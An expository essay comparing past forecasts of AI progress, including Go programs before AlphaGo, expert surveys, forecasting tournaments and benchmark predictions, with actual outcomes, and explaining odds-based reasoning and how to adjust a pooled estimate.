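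Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, doubted that experts had agreed on the longer estimates for Go. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, he says he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect their opinions and calls the claims "cherry-picked". In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Around the same time, specialists at a game AI meeting generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. Google also had a reason to repeat the longer estimates, because they made its result look more impressive.

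Amateurs followed the programs on KGS, a Go server that ranks both people and programs. Strong amateurs hold "dan" ranks, with higher numbers for stronger players. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, from about 2011, one user called the progress stunning and expected better-than-human play in "maybe 10 years". Another user admitted in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that many people had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall. Some of that pessimism came from the programmers. In the thread *Provocative Question*, Ingo Althofer recalled that several of them had expected their main method to hit a limit soon, and that he had believed them.

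Others thought computers had already won at Go. In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei contrasted Hut's forecast of a hundred years with Crazy Stone's 2013 win over Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion. But Ishida had given the program a four-stone head start, which is a large advantage.

### What the match results implied

Those head starts make it possible to measure progress, because the more stones a professional can give a program and still win, the weaker the program is. The website computer-go.info lists matches between people and programs, and *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on the same site, explains how to put them on one scale. It treats a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, as equal to an amateur 9 dan, and subtracts n − ½ grades for a handicap of n stones. A 9-dan professional who gives four stones therefore plays at an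 effective level of 5.5 dan.

The table applies this to some of the games that 9-dan professionals played before AlphaGo.

| Date | Professional | Stones given | Effective level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Chou Chun-Hsun | 7 | 2.5 dan | Professional won both games |
| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki | 4 | 5.5 dan | Program won |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio | 4 | 5.5 dan | One win each |
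| March 2014 | Yoda Norimoto | 4 | 5.5 dan | One win each |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun | 4 | 5.5 dan | Program won |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun | 3 | 6.5 dan | Professional won |

A forecaster in 2012 who extrapolated from the recent rise of about three grades in 20 months would have expected Go programs to reach 9 dan early in 2014. Programs then made almost no progress from 2012 to 2015, and someone who looked only at those results might have refused to give a date. Over the whole period, programs rose from about 2.5 dan to about 6 dan in under five years, and extrapolating from that rate would have put 9 dan around 2019.

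These estimates are crude. The programs ran on anything from laptops to large clusters, and the human ratings came from different systems. Choosing a sensible trend line is also easier when the answer is known. Still, both dates are closer to the actual date than Coulom's 2024 or Levy's 2035.

In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita published an extrapolation projecting that Go programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Brundage notes that progress then slowed. Yamashita's date was nearly right because a later jump made up for the slowdown, and his trend line couldn't have predicted either. A user in the 2012 forum thread extended a similar trend and expected the program Zen to reach 7 dan at slower time settings by that September. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached that rank in January 2016, more than three years later, and Brundage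 still considered it worth reporting.

### Before the match with Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of their five faster, informal games. As a 2-dan professional, he counts as about 6.7 dan on the scale above, so beating him didn't require a program far above the trend. DeepMind then challenged Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional whom many considered the best player in the world.

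Two researchers who had worked on computer Go, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, described expectations just before Lee's match in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*. Experts who had studied Fan's games thought Fan had led for much of his match, and that Lee would have won comfortably. DeepMind agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but said the current version was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud pointed out that only DeepMind could test this, so its optimism might be justified.

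The day before the first game, Brundage wrote that AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee. DeepMind had published ratings for versions of AlphaGo running on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds to think per move. He extrapolated from these ratings to about five minutes per move and found that the extra thinking time alone might bring the program to Lee's level. His estimate assumed that more computation would keep helping as much as before, which nobody outside DeepMind could check.

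AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The experts may well have judged AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui correctly, but those games were five months old by then. A forecaster who gave weight to DeepMind's confidence would have done better, even though DeepMind had an obvious interest in sounding confident.

### Why the jump was hard to foresee

Go programs had improved suddenly once before. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped them, although chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead. In 2006 programmers introduced a better form of Monte Carlo tree search, which let Go programs turn extra computing power into stronger play. From the current position, a program plays out thousands of games partly at random, counts how often each move leads to a win, and spends more of its time on the promising moves. A forecast made in 2005 by extending the existing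 trend would have missed this improvement. About a decade after Deep Blue's win, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that the new algorithm could challenge strong human players.

AlphaGo added neural networks to guide the search. They learned to imitate 30 million moves from expert games, then improved by playing against themselves. This removed the obstacle that Levy had worried about, because a network can learn good shape from examples without anyone having to define it.

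Much of the jump also came from spending. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage estimates that a version with 48 processors and one graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two worked on Facebook's rival program. Yamashita's trend line was based on what small teams achieved with modest computers, so it could hold only until someone made a much bigger effort. Anyone forecasting Go in 2014 needed to consider whether a rich company would take an interest, which Levy admits he hadn't done.

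Knowing Go but not the research could explain the forecasts of Hut and the experts who studied Fan's games, but not those of Levy, who had worked on game-playing programs for most of his adult life, or Coulom, who had built one of the best. Levy and Coulom knew the existing methods very well, and perhaps this made the limits of those methods seem like limits of the field, whereas Bowling, who worked on poker, gave a shorter and more accurate estimate. With so few people, this is only a guess.

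How sudden the change looks also depends on the starting point. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By her count, programs took more than 30 years to reach that level from that of a human beginner.

### The game questions in the 2016 survey

The first ESPAI ran in May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo defeated Lee, so its question about Go was harder. The program had to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. According to the question text, AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played 50,000 in his life.

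The years in the table are converted from the median predicted waits in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Between 24 and 42 people answered each question.

| Milestone | Median date | Verdict in Alexander's 2023 review |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
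| Beat the best at StarCraft II | 2022 | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2023 | Not met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Not met |
| Beat the best at Go with human-like practice | 2034 | Not met |

The poker forecast was the best of these. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion, at Texas hold 'em. All three judges in Alexander's review accepted this as meeting the milestone. The question asked only whether a program could play well enough to win the World Series, though a strict reader could object that Pluribus never entered that tournament, which has thousands of players. The next ESPAI panel, given the same question in 2022, put the milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Those respondents either hadn't heard of Pluribus or read the question more strictly.

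Whether the Atari milestone has been met is more open to dispute. The nearest achievement is DeepMind's Agent57, whose paper, cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), is subtitled *Outperforming the Atari human benchmark*. The benchmark covers 57 games, but Atari's console had hundreds, and the survey question was about "all Atari games". The survey's comparison was with professional game testers, while Alexander's list has the harder comparison with "the best human Atari players". A lenient grader could therefore count the milestone as met in 2020, five years before the median date, but a strict grader might not count it as met yet.

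In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft players, which falls short of beating the best. DeepMind then moved on to other problems. Grace and colleagues explain that in the 2023 round, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI can reach a milestone without anyone building the program, so a grader who waits for a public demonstration may record too late a date or none at all.

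The two accounts of the survey give different forecasts for Go. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report a median of 17.6 years, but Alexander lists mid-2024, about eight years after the survey. His figures look like medians of the raw answers, while theirs come from averaging the curves fitted to both forms of the question. The forecast has already failed if we use Alexander's date, but has eight years left if we use theirs.

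### The forecasts people remember

Hut's hundred-year forecast for Go still turns up in articles about AI, but hardly anyone quotes the poker forecast, which was right to within about a year. Levy's correct date for chess is also much less famous than Simon's wrong one. Suppose people make 200 forecasts about games and 20 turn out badly wrong. If writers retell half of the bad ones and one in twenty of the others, readers will hear of ten failures and nine successes. They might conclude that more than half of such forecasts fail badly, when the true rate is 10%.

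The forecasts described here have the same problem. Most are still known because somebody found them striking, so they can show that large errors happen in both directions, but not how often.

Small accidents of timing can also affect which forecasts are remembered as right. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2-dan Go player, beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 to settle a $1,000 bet. Thirteen months later he lost a rerun 3–1 to another program, Zen. A list that included only the first match would make the people who expected computers to win look foolish.

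Even a famous miss may have been a reasonable forecast. If Coulom meant ten years as a median and thought the chance was the same every year, he gave a computer about a 12% chance of beating a player like Lee by March 2016. Hut's hundred years, read the same way, also gives about 12%. Events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight. Both men were wrong about the same event, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

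## How forecasts of AI benchmarks turned out

We know about Hut's forecast for Go only because a reporter remembered it. Forecasts about AI benchmarks are better documented, because organisers wrote the questions down in advance, collected numerical answers and later compared them with the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right.

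The table lists forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics milestones and AI revenue whose target dates have arrived or are close. Hypermind is a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The publication AI Digest ran a forecasting survey for 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Forecasters | Made in | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
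|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2016 | Dates of 32 milestones | Medians from 2019 to 2066 | By 2023, some early, some late | Mixed |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too low |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened | Too low |
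| Domain experts | 2022 | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Happened | Too low |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | Too late, if the claim holds |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
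| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Todd, for LEAP | 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
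| Todd, for LEAP | 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | METR's longest 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low |

### The 2016 milestones

When Alexander graded the first ESPAI in 2023, he judged its respondents about right overall. For example, their median date for AI writing a high-school history essay was 2023, the year he thinks it happened. He counted six milestones they had expected too early and six too late. By the dates in his own list, they did slightly worse, with six milestones arriving before their median dates and eight arriving after them or overdue, though one of the eight was only half a year late. He admits that it is hard and subjective to say when AI first did something.

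The 2022 panel did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones came earlier than that panel expected, and none came on time or later. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey went out, so respondents may have suspected a trick. But ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

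Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The 2016 answers fit this, since 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. This habit produces good forecasts as long as AI happens to need about ten years for tasks that sound moderately difficult. It is also little help in predicting which task AI will master first, and the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

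A 2023 review also came too soon to test the hardest items. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel said 2037. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. By the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, though on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. Either way, 2066 now looks decades too late, so "about right" applies only to the milestones that respondents thought were near.

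### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks each June for the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tested whether models could recognize actions in videos, and the other whether they could recognize images altered to fool them. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

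When the forecasts were made, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by the 2025 forecast and thought it too high. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the score had already reached 50.3% by June 2022. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on video, but slower on the altered images.

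The MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but can't explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

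Any single deadline is a noisy test of forecasts when scores jump suddenly. The model Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers announced it on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If they had announced it a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high, though the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following years.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the forecasts he entered for the second year with those of other forecasters. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. He ranked Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament, that tournament's superforecasters and, last, Hypermind. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he judged its participants by how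 plausible their 2024 forecasts looked. When he reviewed his own reasoning, he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models also train on more data.

The 69.6% score depended on the contest's rules. The same team scored about ten points higher with a method that used training data the rules excluded. Weeks after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% from a model that could run code, which the contest counted as using a calculator. Someone who looked up "the MATH score in the summer of 2023" could therefore find about 70%, 80% or 84%.

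### The Persuasion Tournament on AI

Four of the AI questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
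| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's entry solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger. The experts had given a gold-medal result an 8.6% chance, a poor forecast with a Brier score of 0.84. The superforecasters did worse, giving it a 2.3% chance and scoring 0.95. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts more clearly, because the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

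Some of the superforecasters' trouble came from not following the news. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage, around July 2022, they were 95% sure that the score on the MATH benchmark would stay below 55% in 2024. The Minerva model reached 50.3% in the same weeks. The experts' forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

The superforecasters and experts were equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, because the superforecasters did better on other topics than they did on AI. For instance, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was. So the people who underestimated AI weren't underestimating technology in general.

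In both groups, the typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasters. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

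### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior people who expected rapid progress, and says half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

The benchmark forecasts were good, both for the three benchmarks in the table and for RE-Bench and OSWorld. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 is the level of a human expert. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

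The survey's accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. These errors offset each other in the combined median, which missed the result by less than one point.

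SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects. Forecasters expected 88% because laboratories compete hard on this test and scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle of the range. But the models Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach the forecast.

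On Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, forecasts were 20 points too low. Many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore depended on what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and their expectations about publication seem to have been wrong.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which means current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve or something similar. It gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22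 billion, so the outdated figure explains some 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest is because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which almost nobody expected.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue. The benchmark figure is close to what good calibration would produce, but it rests on only five results, because everyone who gave a range for a particular benchmark was predicting the same number.

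The survey also asked about four risk ratings that OpenAI gave its own models. OpenAI dropped one category, and the other three ratings rose. Forecasters' median probabilities for those increases were 65%, 60% and 30%. But forecasters overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

A benchmark result can change after forecasts have been graded against it. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld, then raised it to 72.6% after publishing its review. The change doubled the gap between the forecast and the result. OSWorld's maintainers also revised most of the tasks in July, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change, so a forecast from the previous winter was strictly about a different test.

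### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but several forecasts have already proved wrong. Todd, a panel member, compares his answers with the other panellists' and with the results. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the other panellists' forecasts. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

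LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on competitive programming. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. He puts the score a year before that deadline at 53%. Scores on a test like this can depend on which problems and how many attempts someone counts, but his forecast was still too low unless 53% is more than double the true score.

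The Mythos preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's 80% time horizon. That was above the public's forecast for the end of 2026 but below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, which another model still had more than seven months to pass. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the result to May, while Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April, possibly because he is going by the model's release date. Todd's own forecast was six hours, and in October he considered it on track.

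Similarly, in mid-January Planned Obsolescence forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of 2026, and by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low.

AI revenue again grew faster than most people expected. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Most panellists also underestimated AI's use at work. They expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd says he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

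### A famous open problem in mathematics

The largest miss in the table comes from the 2024 ESPAI. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. An AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check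 every step.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, though it mentions controversy. But two days after the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

A successful Lean check shows that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the problem being solved. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI explains the mismatch by saying that its models may have found two different proofs. Todd expects formal validation to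 take perhaps several years.

In November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the company's proof of the first half of another prize problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The harder half remains open. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified this proof. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had reported checking that the proof's formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Both articles can be right if the specialists checked only the code. The later article still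 counts only one of the seven prize problems as solved, by people, before any of these claims.

The Navier–Stokes claim is probably right but not yet validated. This uncertainty hardly matters for grading the forecast. If the Clay Institute accepted the proof in 2030 and a strict judge used that date, the median forecast would still be 24 years too late. The question was also about open problems in general, and Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important ones.

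If respondents thought the chance was the same every year, their median wait of about 30 years gives AI roughly a 4% chance of succeeding within 21 months. Forecasters with much more recent information did little better. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027, and top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave 5% for that year. LEAP's experts, surveyed by Murphy and colleagues, gave a 60% chance by 2040. That forecast looks better because an early arrival doesn't count against it, but the question was also easier to satisfy, since it accepted substantial help from AI.

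### Forecasts that were too fast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own *AI 2027* scenario by estimating how fast each quantity has moved compared with the forecast. For example, the scenario has OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion at publication in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It actually reached $500 billion around October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the forecast pace.

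Their overall figure in February 2026 was 65%. A note from July raises it to about 75% based on newer data, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. The figure depends on how they average. They grouped similar predictions into categories before averaging, which gave 58–66%, but the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual results vary a good deal. SWE-bench Verified was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025 but reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the forecast pace when measured against the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times when measured against the first published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. By September 2026, the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was actually earning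 about $65 billion.

Even at a pace of 65%, *AI 2027* is more accurate than most forecasts in the table. Todd points out that the scenario showed the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which was earlier than their median. A scenario like that should run somewhat ahead of reality if the medians are right.

Company leaders have also predicted too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The one prediction it marks as correct, the Olympiad gold medal, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. The list is short and hand-picked, and its editors use two AI models to check the verdicts.

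### Which group came closest

Todd found that experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI progress, though experts came closest, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the older results. In the Persuasion Tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and Steinhardt also ranked experts ahead of superforecasters.

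In the 2026 LEAP survey, however, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on both questions about METR's 80% horizon. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society more than the experts had. Perhaps they learned from their mistakes. It would be risky to assume that a superforecaster's next forecast about AI will be lower than an expert's.

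Epoch AI found that people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect very fast progress, did well. The project reported that the three who shared their names placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

The claim about company leaders is the hardest to check because they rarely answer the same questions as everyone else. Todd's rule is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Applied to a prediction of AGI in three years, this could mean up to four years if the delay is at most a year, or up to nine if the wait can be three times as long as predicted. Musk's prediction for 2025 also seems to have missed by more than "slightly" suggests, while Amodei's may have been late by only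 months in some companies, a difference that is lost when predictions are recorded only as hits or misses.

AI has been harder than average for forecasting platforms too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes/no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 overall, but by 0.88 on the AI questions.

### Why two points can be a large gain

Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. The same reason applies to many others.

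A gain of two percentage points raises the odds that a model solves a randomly chosen problem by a larger factor when the starting score is lower. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24, while going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Going from 10% to 20% raises them from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25.

Odds are useful here because most benchmarks have a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. A model that improves steadily solves only the easy ones at first, then gets through the middle of the test quickly and slows down again on the last hard problems. If a model starts at 2% and its odds (the ratio of problems solved to problems missed) double every four months, it will score about 14% after one year, 57% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four.

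| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% |

Someone who sees the first two scores and adds two points every four months will forecast 18% for month 32, when the real score is 84%. If she then assumes the score will keep rising by 15 points at a time, her forecasts near the top will be too high.

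We can also use odds to compare the misses in the table.

| Question | Error in points | Odds wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 38 too low | 7.0 |
| MMLU, 2022 | 11 too low | 1.6 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 20 too low | 2.8 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 13 too low | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 7 too high | 1.7 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 1 too low | 1.03 |

The survey overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by about half as many percentage points as it underestimated the OSWorld score. The two errors are nearly the same size when measured in odds, so the survey's benchmark errors were less one-sided than they appear in percentage points.

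Real progress is less steady than in the invented example. On FrontierMath, the odds rose about 15-fold when OpenAI announced o3, roughly doubled during 2025, and then rose more than 20-fold by September 2026. (OpenAI measured the 24% for o3 itself. Epoch AI's best figure for the same model was 18.7%, which would make the rise in 2025 threefold.) The forecast for 2025 was so accurate partly because progress on this test was slow in the year after o3.

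### How many separate surprises

Most of the errors in the table are in the same direction, but many have the same cause. Epoch AI has found that AI capabilities improved faster from 2024 onward than before. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who reasoned like this would have made forecasts that were too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and open mathematics problems.

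The misses on MATH and MMLU in 2022 came before that and need their own explanation. Revenue may also be partly separate, since it depends on customers as well as on models. That makes about three independent surprises. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, ten independent forecasts would all be too low about one time in a thousand, but three would all be too low one time in eight.

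The choice of benchmarks could also bias the results toward forecasts that were too low. Researchers build new benchmarks that current models do badly on because models have outgrown the old ones, so forecasters often first see a benchmark when scores are near zero. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested collecting data on how quickly scores rise after a benchmark appears, and gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew how common such jumps are would have put more probability on a high MATH score, even without foreseeing Minerva.

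AI laboratories work hardest on the most closely watched tests. Several of the results that fell short of forecasts were on measures that no company could advertise as a high score, such as resistance to altered images. Another was how much AI speeds up AI research, which Lifland and Kokotajlo found to be behind the pace in their scenario. Milestones of this kind may well arrive later than a forecaster would guess from the benchmark record.

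## How a combined estimate is adjusted and updated

A pooled forecast applies to the specific questions in its sources, as of the dates when people answered them. A forecaster's own question usually defines success differently, rests on different assumptions about the world, and comes after further developments.

Suppose that in late November 2026, a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that by the end of 2028 a company will be selling an AI system that can do nearly any job people do entirely at a computer, as well as a typical worker and at no greater cost. She has combined a year-old survey, a platform forecast and a market price into an estimate of 24%. The milestone and all the numbers are invented. Each step below changes the estimate, and she rounds it to a whole percentage each time.

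### Matching the event

Few sources will have asked about exactly her milestone. The best-known ones differ from it, and from each other, in the following ways.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Standard | Highest cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Less than people cost | Nobody |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Less than people cost | Nobody |
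| LEAP's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times what people cost | A majority of the panel |
| Metaculus, weak | A conversation test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics and an Atari game | Fixed pass marks | No limit | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, strong | A set of tests that includes robotics | Fixed pass marks | No limit | Metaculus |

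The easiest conversion is between two events when one can't happen without the other. Sarma and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its deployment and effects on society. The forecaster's sources give the chance that a suitable system will exist, but she needs the chance that one will be on sale. She thinks that if the system exists by the end of 2028, there is a 75% chance that someone will be selling it by then. Multiplying 24% by 0.75 gives **18%**. To convert a forecast about sales into one about existence, she would divide by 0.75 instead.

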